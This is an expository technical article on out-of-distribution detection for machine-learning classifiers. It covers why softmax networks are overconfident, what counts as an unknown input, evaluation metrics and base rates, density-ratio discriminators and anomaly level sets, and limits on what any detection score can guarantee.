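# Out-of-distribution detection as binary classification, and the problem of a diverse unknown class

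## The task of telling known inputs from unknown ones

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of deciding whether an input to a machine-learning model is of the same kind as the examples the model learned from. The model's measured accuracy holds for new inputs from the same source as those examples, but in use the model will also receive inputs from elsewhere. A detector is meant to catch these so that the system can decline to answer, hand over to a person or switch to a safe behaviour. The concern is much older than neural networks. Statisticians were already defining "discordant observations" in the nineteenth century, as Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues recount in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020).

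CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs showing ten kinds of object, including airplanes, birds and trucks. A neural network trained to classify them computes ten numbers f_1 to f_10 for each picture, one per class, and the softmax function turns these into probabilities: p_k = exp(f_k) / Σ_j exp(f_j). The probabilities add up to one whatever the picture shows, and there is no eleventh output for "none of these". If the picture shows an apple, the network therefore still labels it as one of the ten classes, such as bird or truck.

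Equal probabilities, a tenth for each class, would be a usable sign that an input is unknown, but they seldom occur. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, point to the exponential in the formula, which turns small differences between the f_k into large differences in probability. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, the highest probability assigned to any digit averaged 91%.

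*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that, under a mild condition on the weights, a ReLU network's top probability tends to 1 as almost any input is scaled up without limit. ReLU networks, a very common family whose units pass on positive signals and set negative ones to zero, divide the space of inputs into finitely many regions and compute a linear function (plus a constant) in each. Past some point, the scaled input stays in a single region, where the ten outputs grow at different rates, so the gap between the largest and the rest keeps widening. Pixel values have an upper limit, so the theorem does not apply directly to images, but it does show that nothing in the design of such a network ties confidence to closeness to the training data. Some other designs avoid this problem, such as radial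 basis function networks, where each unit's response fades with distance from a training point and the probabilities become nearly even far from the data.

### What counts as unknown

An in-distribution input, or known input, is one drawn from the distribution that produced the model's training data. An out-of-distribution (OoD) input, or unknown input, is one drawn from any other distribution. Taken literally, this definition of OoD is very broad, since even a slightly different camera produces a different distribution. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) propose a stricter definition in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a widely used benchmark, which requires that the new distribution barely overlap with the training distribution. For any share below 100%, some region of the input space must hold more than that share of the new distribution's probability and an arbitrarily small share of the training distribution's.

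For photographs, researchers mostly define unknown inputs by their content. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, call an image unknown if it contains no object from any known class, even in the background. The rule is hard to follow. They checked 400 random images from each of the usual "unknown" test sets for ImageNet-1K, which has a thousand classes, and found known objects in 59.5% of the images from one set and 57.0% from another. When a detector correctly accepts such an image, the test counts it as an error.

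Inputs can differ from the training data in two ways. In semantic shift, the input belongs to a new class, so the correct label is not among those the model can give. In covariate shift, the input looks different because conditions have changed, but the existing labels still apply. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) illustrates both with a classifier of dogs and cats. A fox would be an example of semantic shift, and a dog in a raincoat against a dark background would be an example of covariate shift. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) reviews safety-critical cases, such as a vision model trained on daytime images but used at night, and a car developed for European roads that encounters a Chinese traffic sign.

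The model should reject the fox, because every answer it has is wrong. It is less clear what it should do with the dog in the raincoat, because there is a correct answer and a good classifier would give it. For this reason, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, treat the detection of new classes as the mainstream task, with exceptions such as medical imaging, where a cautious system may have to refuse anything that deviates from its training data. Zhang and colleagues also run "full-spectrum" tests, in which a blurry dog counts as known and the detector must accept it. All the methods they tried did considerably worse on these tests. Usage of the term "out-of-distribution" has not settled, and *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), on landing aircraft by camera, still describes a continuum of interpretations.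 Most published results concern new classes.

Several neighbouring fields work on nearly the same problem under other names. Anomaly detection treats all the known data as one "normal" class and flags deviations of either kind; its training data may contain a few unnoticed anomalies. Novelty detection starts from clean data and looks for new classes, but doesn't have to classify the known inputs. Open-set recognition has to do both. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that trains on K of a dataset's N classes, is tested on all N, and must classify inputs from the K classes and reject the rest. OoD detection for a classifier is the same double task. According to *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (2024), the main difference is how researchers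 build the benchmark: open-set recognition splits one dataset by class, while OoD detection takes its unknowns from other datasets. Open-set recognition also discourages extra training data by design, which rules out showing the model examples of unknown inputs, whereas OoD detection allows it.

### Scores, thresholds and error rates

A detector almost always computes a score S(x), higher for inputs that look more known, and accepts x when S(x) is at least some threshold λ. (Some authors flip the sign.) The simplest score, proposed by Hendrycks and Gimpel, is the largest softmax probability. It can work despite the 91% on random noise, because a score only has to rank inputs and real digits tend to get even higher probabilities.

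The usual measure of ranking is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability P(S(known) > S(unknown)) that a randomly chosen known input scores higher than a randomly chosen unknown one. Random scoring gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The digit classifier had an AUROC of 0.90 against the noise.

AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a working system has to use one. FPR95 is the share of unknown inputs the detector accepts when the threshold λ is set so that it accepts 95% of known inputs, so lower is better. Papers differ in which class they count as positive, which matters when comparing their results. Zhang and colleagues count unknown inputs as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of known inputs rejected when the detector catches 95% of unknown ones.

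The two measures can give quite different impressions of the same detector. With CIFAR-10 as the known data and fairly similar pictures as the unknown, *RankOOD* (2025) reports an AUROC of 88.0% and an FPR95 of 48.2% for the largest-probability score. This FPR95 means that getting 95% of one kind of input right misclassifies nearly half of the other kind, whichever kind is treated as positive. On ImageNet-1K, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, averaged several scores computed from the classifier's outputs over 14 models and found that more than 60% of unknown inputs were accepted as known at the 95% setting.

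Measured performance depends heavily on which unknown inputs are in the test. Near OoD inputs resemble the known classes, and far OoD inputs do not. In the benchmark of Zhang and colleagues, the near set for CIFAR-10 consists of photographs of other objects, such as bottles and apples, and the far set consists of digits, textures and scenery. Near inputs are usually harder to detect. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Training had not required the features that distinguish dogs from cats, so dogs and cats overlapped in the network's internal representation. A score based on distance in that representation reached an AUROC of 0.537, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance.

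"Near" is used more loosely than it appears, though. ImageNet's thousand classes cover so much that similarity of meaning doesn't cleanly separate near test sets from far ones, so Zhang and colleagues sort the sets by how badly detectors do on them. "Near" then means "hard". *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) also applies "near" and "far" to changed conditions, according to how much the statistics of the input have shifted.

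Similarity to the training data does not always make an unknown input harder to detect. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a skin lesion classifier on images without ink marks, then tested whether detectors could flag images with ink. Red ink, which is close in colour to the lesions, was easier to detect than black ink, with a 31.5% higher AUROC for one distance-based score. Most of the 40 methods tested across seven benchmarks showed a similar difference. The researchers explain the effect in distance-based methods by noting that these methods discount directions in which the network's representation of the training data varies a lot, and colour already varies a lot in that representation. Detection therefore depends on what the classifier attends to as well as on how far the input lies from the training data overall.

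### When unknown inputs are rare

Neither AUROC nor FPR95 accounts for how common unknown inputs are, which is a serious omission for anyone who has to act on the flags.

Suppose a detector receives 10,000 inputs, of which 100 (1%) are unknown. It flags 90% of the unknown inputs and wrongly flags 5% of the known ones. In the terms above, its FPR95 is 10%, far better than the results just quoted. It raises 90 correct flags and 495 false ones (5% of the 9,900 known inputs), so about 15% of its 585 flags are correct.

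If the same detector is tested on a set that is half known and half unknown inputs, about 95% of its flags are correct. When unknown inputs are only 1% of the traffic, the share of known inputs it flags by mistake would have to fall from 5% to about 0.9% for even half of its flags to be correct.

Test sets are often closer to an even split of known and unknown inputs than to the case where unknown inputs are rare. When Hendrycks and Gimpel tested a CIFAR-10 classifier against photographs of scenes, the unknown images made up 67% of the test. They knew about the problem and also reported the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the share of flags that are right, averaged over stricter and looser thresholds. In one of their text experiments, the known inputs were film reviews and the unknown ones, which made up 11% of the test, were reviews of other products. The AUROC was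 95%, but the area under the precision-recall curve, with unknown inputs as the class to find, was 60%.

### One class that can be sampled and one that cannot

Out-of-distribution detection resembles ordinary binary classification in that it has a score, a threshold and two kinds of error. Training a classifier to separate known inputs from unknown ones requires examples of both, and the difficulty lies in collecting the unknown ones. Known inputs all come from the same process, so more data from that process gives a better picture of the class. Unknown inputs share only the fact that they did not come from it. For a dog-and-cat classifier, the unknown class includes foxes, apples, scanned invoices and the grey frames from a broken camera.

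Ruff and colleagues define anomalies as the points where p(x), the probability density of normal data, is at most some small threshold τ. The normal region, where p(x) exceeds τ, is usually assumed to be small and bounded, while its complement need not be either. A few labelled anomalies are therefore rarely representative of a coherent class. With representative samples of both normal and anomalous data, Ruff and colleagues observe, the problem would be supervised classification rather than anomaly detection in the strict sense.

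Li and colleagues make the same point about a classifier with the outputs "cats", "dogs" and "anything else". The third output can work if its training examples share some structure and represent the inputs the classifier will receive later. In driving, however, strange things are certain to turn up, and they are different each time.

The difficulty also affects the test set. Bitterwolf and colleagues assembled their own collection of 5,879 unknown images in 64 classes, with each image checked by eye. They noted that they could not choose the classes at random, because no one can sample at random from the concepts that might occur in use, so they aimed for variety and difficulty. An AUROC computed on such a collection measures how well a detector separates known inputs from those particular images, not how well it would handle other unknown inputs.

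The designer of a detector still has to decide what, if anything, will represent the unknown class during training. One option is to model only the known data and flag inputs that fit the model badly. Even this can involve a hidden assumption about the unknown class. Ruff and colleagues point out that several classical methods of this kind implicitly treat anomalies as spread evenly over the input space.

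Another option is artificial noise. Hein and colleagues made half of their noise images by shuffling the pixels of training images and half by drawing pixels at random, then blurred them all and stretched the contrast back to the full range. Each training batch was half real images and half noise.

Training outliers are examples labelled "unknown" and used in training. They can be noise images or real data collected from elsewhere, such as stock photographs for an image model or English Wikipedia for a text model. Outlier Exposure uses collected data to train a classifier to assign equal probability to each of its classes when an input belongs to none of them. One can also train a binary discriminator, a classifier that separates the training outliers from the known inputs. Its output estimates a density ratio, which is how much more probable an input is among the known data than among the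 particular outliers used in training.

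## What a binary classifier learns from known inputs and example outliers

A designer with known inputs and some training outliers can train a binary discriminator on both with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. For each input x, the discriminator outputs a number q(x) between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that x is known. The loss is −log q(x) when x is a known input and −log(1 − q(x)) when x is an outlier. For example, an outlier with q = 0.6 has a loss of 0.92, and one with q = 0.99 has a loss of 4.6.

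With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, one can work out exactly which q minimises this loss. Let p(x|i) be the probability density of known inputs at x and p(x|o) that of the training outliers (i for "in", o for "out"). Let p(i) and p(o) be the shares of the two kinds in the training data. The average loss is

∫ [ −p(x|i)p(i) log q(x) − p(x|o)p(o) log(1 − q(x)) ] dx.

The value of q at one input has no effect on the loss at any other, so it is enough to minimise the bracket for each x separately. Write a for p(x|i)p(i) and b for p(x|o)p(o). The bracket is then −a log q − b log(1 − q), and its derivative with respect to q is −a/q + b/(1 − q). This equals zero when a(1 − q) = bq, that is, when q = a/(a + b). The second derivative, a/q² + b/(1 − q)², is positive, so this point is the minimum:

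q*(x) = p(i|x) = p(x|i)p(i) / [p(x|i)p(i) + p(x|o)p(o)].

By Bayes' rule, this is the probability that an input drawn from the training mixture is a known one, given that it lies at x. Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use this "Bayes-optimal" discriminator as a common reference for comparing detectors that train on outliers.

### Density ratio, ranking and class proportions

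Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by p(x|o)p(i) gives

q*(x) = r(x) / (r(x) + λ),

where r(x) = p(x|i)/p(x|o) is the density ratio and λ = p(o)/p(i) is the number of outliers per known input in training. Whatever λ is, q* rises with r, so the optimal discriminator ranks inputs by their density ratio.

The proportion of outliers in the training data changes the threshold needed to accept the same inputs, but not how an optimal classifier ranks them. Suppose two inputs have known-to-outlier density ratios of 4 and 2. If half the training data are outliers, the optimal outputs are 0.80 and 0.67. With nine outliers per known input, they are 0.31 and 0.18. The first input ranks higher both times, but a threshold of 0.5 accepts both inputs in the first case and neither in the second.

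AUROC and FPR95 depend only on the ranking, so the proportions do not affect them either. Bitterwolf and colleagues also prove that, conversely, if two scores have the same AUROC for every pair of known and unknown distributions, one score must be a strictly increasing function of the other. Their proof uses distributions that each put all their probability on a single input. The AUROC is then 1, 0.5 or 0, depending on which input scores higher or whether they tie, so two scores with equal AUROCs must order every pair of inputs the same way.

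Training proportions seldom match those in use, but the formula makes this easy to correct. Suppose a discriminator trained on equal numbers of known inputs and outliers gives an input q = 0.1, which corresponds to a density ratio of 1/9. If only 1% of the inputs in use are unknown, λ should be 1/99, and the probability that this input is known rises from 10% to 92%. This assumes that the unknown inputs in use resemble the training outliers.

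Under the same assumption, a threshold on the density ratio catches the largest possible share of unknown inputs for any given rate of false alarms on known ones. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) derives this from the Neyman–Pearson lemma. The guarantee covers only a single unknown distribution, and no score is best against all of them.

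The formula also holds only where p(x|i) or p(x|o) is above zero. If a dog-and-cat detector is trained with scanned invoices as its outliers, a photograph of a fox has practically no density under either distribution. The ratio there is 0/0, and the loss does not constrain q. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore recommend a training out-distribution that covers the whole input space. They also warn that a real network may approach the optimum extremely slowly.

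### Anomalies as low density relative to a reference

Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005), in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, arrived at the same classifier without starting from a set of outliers. They considered systems that produce only unlabelled data, such as jet engine vibrations or network traffic, where someone first has to define an anomaly. Their definition, like the one Ruff and colleagues use, sets a threshold on density, but it also specifies what the density is measured against.

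Q is the unknown distribution that generates the data, and μ is a reference distribution, which the user normally chooses. The function h is the density of Q relative to μ, so h(x) = 3 means that the data are three times as concentrated around x as draws from μ would be. An input is anomalous if h(x) is at or below a threshold ρ, which the user also chooses. The remaining inputs form a density level set, {h > ρ}.

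Finding this set turns out to be a classification problem. Label the data as positive and draws from μ as negative, and give the positives a total weight of s and the negatives 1 − s. Since h is the density ratio with μ in the role of the outliers, the probability that an input at x is positive is

s·h(x) / (s·h(x) + 1 − s).

This probability exceeds one half exactly when h(x) > (1 − s)/s. Setting s = 1/(1 + ρ) makes this threshold ρ, so picking the more probable class recovers the level set {x : h(x) > ρ}. For ρ = 0.1, s is about 0.91, and the positives carry ten times the weight of the negatives.

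The result also solved a problem of measurement. Researchers had been judging a detector by the share of μ that falls where the detector disagrees with the true level set. No one can compute that share, because the true level set is unknown, and Steinwart and colleagues strongly doubted that any method could estimate it from test data with guaranteed accuracy. The weighted classification error has no such difficulty:

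R = [1/(1 + ρ)] × (share of the data flagged) + [ρ/(1 + ρ)] × (share of μ accepted).

The first share comes from held-out data and the second from fresh draws from μ. Steinwart and colleagues prove that a sequence of detectors approaches the lowest possible R exactly when its disagreement with the true level set shrinks to zero. Classification error is therefore a valid measure of anomaly detection as they define it, so an engineer can use it to compare and tune detectors without labelled anomalies.

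The two measures can shrink at different speeds, though. Misplacing an input whose density is close to ρ adds almost nothing to R, so the error in the set can be larger than a low R suggests. If the share of μ where h is within t of ρ is proportional to t, the disagreement can be as large as the square root of the excess in R, up to a constant factor. An excess of 0.0001 then allows a disagreement of around 0.01.

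Steinwart and colleagues used R to compare four methods on 16 months of traffic from one computer in normal use, with 12 measurements for each of 11,664 hours. One method was a two-class support vector machine (SVM, a classifier that looks for a wide margin between two classes), trained to separate the traffic from draws from a uniform μ. The others were a one-class SVM, a single Gaussian and a mixture of Gaussians, all trained on the traffic alone. The two-class SVM did about as well as the mixture, and both had much lower error than the other two methods at nearly every ρ.

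The test used only real traffic and uniform noise, with no labelled attacks. It therefore showed that the two-class SVM could enclose the traffic in a small volume while raising few alarms, but not whether intrusions would fall outside that volume. The researchers also acknowledged that the comparison may have been unfair to the one-class SVM, which does not use a reference distribution.

Their classifier finds the level set for one value of ρ, whereas cross-entropy recovers a complete ranking. Menon and Williamson (2018), in *A loss framework for calibrated anomaly detection*, explain the difference by writing a loss as a weighted sum of simple classification errors, one for each possible threshold. A loss with all its weight on one threshold recovers only the level set at that threshold, while cross-entropy puts some weight on every threshold, so minimizing it recovers the whole density.

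A detector doesn't need this much, because it doesn't have to rank ordinary inputs against each other. Menon and Williamson therefore remove the loss's weight above a chosen threshold. The optimum of the resulting loss still tracks the density where the density is below the threshold, and elsewhere it only has to stay above the threshold.

### The reference is part of the definition

Steinwart and colleagues emphasise that μ and ρ together define what an anomaly is. For the same data, a different μ gives a different h and therefore different anomalies. Classical methods that treat anomalies as evenly spread are implicitly using a uniform μ.

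Suppose that 5% of a network's traffic consists of unlabelled attacks and that μ is the true distribution of attacks. The probability that an input at x is an attack is then 0.05/h(x), which is at least one half exactly when h(x) ≤ 0.1. The level set at ρ = 0.1, twice the share of attacks, therefore separates attacks from normal traffic as well as possible. In practice, as Steinwart and colleagues say, the user has to guess both μ and ρ.

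This also limits what their theory can justify. Adding artificial outliers to unlabelled data and training a classifier was already a well-known trick. They prove that a suitably tuned SVM trained this way converges to the correct level set as the samples grow, but the proof requires the artificial outliers to come from the μ in the definition. They warn that other ways of generating outliers may lead to bad results.

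A uniform reference is not neutral, because what counts as uniform depends on how one measures the inputs. For example, if the side lengths of a collection of squares are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 metre, the density in terms of side length is 1 everywhere, and no square is more anomalous than another. In terms of area A, the density of the same squares is 1/(2√A), which is 5 at 0.01 m² and 0.5 at 1 m², so the largest squares look the most anomalous.

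A density ratio does not have this problem. Suppose the training outliers are squares with uniformly distributed areas. Their density is 1 when measured by area, so the ratio is 1/(2√A). Their density is 2L when measured by side length L, so the ratio is 1/(2L). These ratios are equal because L = √A. Changing the measurement multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor, which cancels.

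Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, prove that an invertible change of coordinates can make the exact density rank the inputs in practically any order, even if the change alters only one coordinate. The new coordinates carry the same information as the old ones, so a detector that relies on density alone can fail even when its density model is perfect.

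One of their examples uses ordinary colour values. Almost all the pixels in an image are near-black, about one in a thousand is white, and about one in ten thousand is a particular dark grey. A person would pick out the white pixels as the odd ones. But the near-black shades occupy a thousand times as much of the colour space as the white ones, so the two have the same density, and density scoring flags only the grey pixels.

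Le Lan and Dinh concede that few people choose coordinates to defeat a detector, but they point out that cameras and image processing also transform the input, and nobody designed those transformations with anomaly detection in mind. They consider density ratios more promising because the assumption is explicit, although someone still has to specify the background distribution in the denominator.

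### Density alone as a classifier against noise

Uniform noise is one possible background. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the noise has density 1 at every possible image, so the density ratio is simply p(x|i). The optimal discriminator becomes

q*(x) = p(x|i) / (p(x|i) + λ),

which rises with p(x|i). Scoring inputs by their exact density under the known data therefore gives the same ranking as the optimal discriminator between known data and uniform noise, as Bitterwolf and colleagues point out. The equivalence extends to detectors that fit one density model to the known data and another to a background set, then score by the ratio of the two. The optimal discriminator between those two sets is p(x|i)/(p(x|i) + λp(x|o)), which again produces the same ranking.

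Järve and colleagues prove that density would be the best possible score if unknown inputs followed a uniform distribution. But for an image model, the unknown inputs that matter are mostly other images. A discriminator can tell photographs from noise by checking whether neighbouring pixels have similar colours, but that check doesn't distinguish a photograph of an apple from one of a truck.

When CIFAR-10 is the known data, the exact density would in principle separate a photograph of a truck from one of an apple, because CIFAR-10 has a class for trucks and none for apples. But training against uniform noise doesn't require the discriminator to learn this difference. Uniform noise almost never produces anything like a photograph, so the loss falls almost to zero within a few passes through the data, while the output for unfamiliar photographs still depends largely on chance.

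Bitterwolf and colleagues confirmed this with a discriminator trained to separate CIFAR-10 images from uniform noise. Its AUROC was 1.00 on the noise but averaged 0.46 over seven other kinds of unknown image. Two generative models that estimate density directly averaged 0.57 and 0.58. On photographs of house numbers, the discriminator scored 0.71 and one of the generative models scored 0.07, which means that the generative model nearly always gave the house numbers a higher density than the CIFAR-10 images. These methods have the same theoretical optimum, so such large differences show that they were not all close to it.

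Estimating density in a better space than raw pixels might help. Järve and colleagues used a diffusion model (a generative model that learns to remove noise) to estimate density in the internal representation of a trained image classifier. With CIFAR-10 as the known data, the AUROC was 0.87 on near unknowns and 0.92 on far ones, not much below the best figures in their comparison, 0.91 and 0.93.

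With 200 ImageNet classes as the known data, it fell to 0.52 and 0.64. The researchers suspect that their model was too small for 200 classes, and it probably did fit poorly, since a plain Gaussian on the same representation reached 0.71 and 0.77. But the best existing methods reached 0.84 and 0.94, so using a classifier's representation is not enough to make density a reliable score.

### Why noise cannot fill a high-dimensional space

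In theory, uniform noise covers every possible input, as Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend, but a finite sample covers very little. If each of ten axes is divided into ten bins, the space has ten billion cells, and a million noise samples reach at most one in ten thousand of them. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 dimensions (32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each), so even with two bins per axis, the number of cells has 925 digits. Ruff and colleagues note that classification against uniform noise finds the right level set given unlimited data, but quickly becomes ineffective as the dimension grows.

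Counting cells exaggerates the difficulty when the data are simple. In two artificial experiments in ten dimensions, Steinwart and colleagues trained their SVM on 1,000 data points and 2,000 noise points, and the noise points could reach only one cell in five million. For most values of ρ, the SVM still came second only to Gaussian models, which suited the data because they were approximately Gaussian, with one or two peaks. The SVM's output varies smoothly between training points, so it can draw a reasonable boundary around a smooth cluster without a sample in every cell.

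Smoothness gives only a weak guarantee in high dimensions. Steinwart, Hush and Scovel, in *Density Level Detection is Classification* (2004), prove a bound on the excess error of this SVM when it trains on n data points and n noise points. The bound shrinks roughly as n^(−α/(2α+1)), where α describes how sharply the density moves away from ρ on either side of the boundary. For a density that crosses ρ at a steady slope along a smooth boundary, with a uniform μ, the condition on α is α < 2/d in d dimensions. Halving the bound then takes at least about 2^(2+d/2) times as much data, which is a factor of 128 in ten dimensions and 2^1538 in 3,072 dimensions.

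An upper bound like this does not rule out better performance on particular data. But Menon and Williamson point out that without some assumption of smoothness, even the best method needs an amount of data that grows exponentially with the dimension. This holds for finding a single level set as well as for estimating the whole density.

High dimension helps this kind of training because almost every noise point is correctly labeled "anomalous". *Interpretable, Multidimensional, Multimodal Anomaly Detection with Negative Sampling* (2020), on detecting device failures, trains a classifier on device data against uniform noise and observes that the noise hardly ever lands among the normal data. If normal values take up 80% of the range on each axis, a random point has an 11% chance of being normal on every axis in ten dimensions, and a chance of about two in ten billion in a hundred dimensions.

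Very little of the noise lands near the normal data. In a hundred dimensions, a box that covers 90% of each axis contains only about three in 100,000 noise points, so the classifier has few examples from which to learn where the boundary should be. A loose boundary may be enough to detect machine failures that push several sensor readings far out of range. It is much less useful for a photo classifier, because a picture of an unfamiliar object resembles the known pictures far more than almost any noise sample does.

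## What can be guaranteed when the unknown inputs are unrestricted

In statistical terms, a detector tests the null hypothesis that an input x comes from the known distribution P against the alternative that x comes from some other distribution Q. The detector's power is the share of unknown inputs it catches.

Stanford University's *STATS 300A Lecture 12* (2015) describes the usual way to balance power against false alarms, which goes back to Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson. The designer caps the false-alarm rate at some level α, such as 5%, and then maximizes power. If only one Q is possible, the best rule is the density-ratio threshold from the Neyman–Pearson lemma. This rule flags x when q(x)/p(x) > c, where p and q are the densities of P and Q, and c is set so that the false-alarm rate is exactly α.

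The proof is short. Take any other rule with a false-alarm rate of at most α. Inputs that only the first rule flags have q > cp, and inputs that only the other rule flags have q ≤ cp. Adding up these differences over all inputs gives

power(first) − power(other) ≥ c × [false alarms(first) − false alarms(other)].

The right-hand side is at least zero because the first rule has the highest false-alarm rate allowed, so the other rule cannot catch more. Simon Fraser University's *STAT 801 Lecture 20* shows that the first rule also minimises the miss rate plus c times the false-alarm rate.

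### Two alternatives with opposite best tests

Suppose each input is a single number and known inputs follow N(0,1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. If unknown inputs follow N(2,1), then q(x)/p(x) = exp(2x − 2), which rises with x. The best score is therefore −x, which treats lower numbers as more likely to be known. Its AUROC is the probability that a random unknown input is larger than a random known one. The unknown input minus the known one follows N(2,2), so this probability is Φ(2/√2) = 0.921, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With false alarms capped at 5%, the rule flags every x above 1.645 and catches 63.9% of unknown inputs.

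Now suppose the unknown inputs follow N(−2,1) instead. The ratio becomes exp(−2x − 2), which falls with x, so the best score is x. The old score, −x, has an AUROC of only 0.079, and its 5% rule detects about one unknown input in 7,000.

No test here is uniformly most powerful, meaning best against every alternative, because the lemma requires opposite rankings for the two alternatives.

### What hedging buys and what it costs

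The density of N(0,1) falls equally fast on both sides of zero, so a density score ranks inputs by their distance from zero. Its AUROC against N(2,1) is the probability that a random unknown input Y is farther from zero than a random known input X. This happens when Y − X and Y + X have the same sign. These two variables are independent and both follow N(2,2), so the probability is 0.921² + 0.079² = 0.855. By symmetry, the AUROC against N(−2,1) is the same.

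| Score | AUROC against N(2,1) | AUROC against N(−2,1) |
|---|---|---|
| −x | 0.921 | 0.079 |
| Density of N(0,1) | 0.855 | 0.855 |

At a 5% false-alarm rate, the density rule flags inputs beyond ±1.96 and catches 51.6% of the unknown inputs on either side. This is about 12 percentage points less than a one-sided rule would catch if the designer guessed the right side, but a one-sided rule would catch almost none if the guess were wrong.

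No score can guarantee an AUROC above 0.855 against both alternatives. If unknown inputs come equally often from each side, the density ratio depends only on the distance from zero, so the density score is the best against that mixture. A score with an AUROC above 0.855 on both sides would also beat the density score on the mixture, which is impossible. According to Simon Fraser University's lecture notes, the two-sided test is also the most powerful of the unbiased tests, which are those whose detection rate is never below their false-alarm rate for any alternative.

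Hedging becomes less effective as the number of directions in which an unknown input might differ increases. Suppose the known inputs follow a standard normal distribution in d dimensions and the unknown inputs follow the same distribution shifted by 2. If the direction of the shift is known, the best AUROC is 0.921 for any d. If the shift could be in any direction, the density score is again the best hedge, but its AUROC falls to about 0.58 in 100 dimensions and 0.51 in 3,072, the dimension of a CIFAR-10 picture. Real photographs are not distributed like this, but the calculation shows how little a detector can achieve by guarding against every direction equally.

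*On the Foundations of Adversarial Single-Class Classification* (El-Yaniv and Nisenson, 2010) treats hedging as a game. The learner chooses a probability of rejecting each input, keeping the average over known inputs at or below α, and an adversary then chooses the unknown distribution. If the adversary can choose any distribution, it can always send the input that the learner is least likely to reject. That input's rejection probability cannot exceed the average over known inputs, so the learner cannot guarantee catching more than a fraction α of unknown inputs. For α = 5%, rejecting 5% of all inputs at random already achieves this.

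El-Yaniv and Nisenson also show that random rejection can outperform fixed rules. For example, if the known inputs are ten equally common values and the cap is 10%, a fixed rule can reject only one of the values, so the adversary can always get through by sending any of the others. If the learner instead rejects every input with probability 10%, it stops the adversary 10% of the time.

### Every score fails against some unknown inputs

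*Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proves a related result for a designer who knows exactly the distribution P of known inputs. A detector's score reduces each input to one number. If different inputs share a score, moving probability between them gives a new distribution of inputs with the same distribution of scores. If the unknown inputs follow this new distribution, the detector flags known and unknown inputs equally often at every threshold.

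In the Gaussian example, 1.5 and −1.5 have the same density. If the unknown inputs are the absolute values of known inputs, the density score has an AUROC of exactly 0.5, even though unknown inputs are never negative. The score −x reaches 0.75 on the same inputs. In two dimensions, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath move every point onto a diagonal line while keeping its distance from the centre. The difference is obvious in a plot, but the density score is again at chance.

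A different argument covers scores that never give two inputs the same value. Suppose a source of unknown inputs produces only y, a single input drawn at random from the known inputs. Averaged over all choices of y, the AUROC is 0.5, because this amounts to comparing two random known inputs. The AUROC must therefore be 0.5 or less for at least one such source.

Where known and unknown inputs overlap, an incorrect model of the known data can detect unknown inputs better than the correct one. If the known data follow N(0,1), scoring by the density of N(−1,1) instead of the true density raises the AUROC against N(2,1) from 0.855 to 0.919, but lowers it against N(−2,1) to 0.5. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath found the same effect with images. Their known data were samples from a generative model, whose exact density they could compute, and their unknown data were photographs of celebrities. Scoring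 by the exact density gave an AUROC of 0.96, while scoring by a second, partly trained model gave 0.98.

Something similar happens with trained image classifiers. Li and colleagues took a score based on distance in a classifier's internal representation and kept only the directions most useful for detecting a particular set of unknown images. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the 32 directions that helped most with one set made detection worse on two others, and finding them required access to the unknown images.

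Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, derive how best to adjust a network's internal signals before scoring them. The best adjustment depends on the distribution they assume for unknown inputs. For instance, setting small signals to zero suits distributions with heavier tails. But they found a compromise that ranked in the top three of 21 methods on every dataset and network they tested.

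### Learning a detector from known inputs alone

So far, the designer has known P exactly. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) study whether an algorithm can learn a detector from samples of P alone. Their article extends a 2022 paper, *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, with results for AUROC.

They call a known distribution mixed with an unknown one a domain, and the set of domains that might occur a domain space. The algorithm A receives a sample S of n labelled known inputs and picks a rule h from a set H, such as everything a particular network can compute. The risk R_D(h) is the rule's average loss on domain D, counting both errors on known inputs and missed unknown ones. Detection is learnable if some algorithm satisfies

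E[R_D(A(S)) − inf R_D(h)] ≤ ε(n) for every domain D in the space,

where inf R_D(h) is the lowest risk that rules in H can approach, and ε(n) shrinks to zero as n grows. A single ε(n) has to work for all the domains. The AUROC version replaces excess risk with the shortfall from the best possible AUROC.

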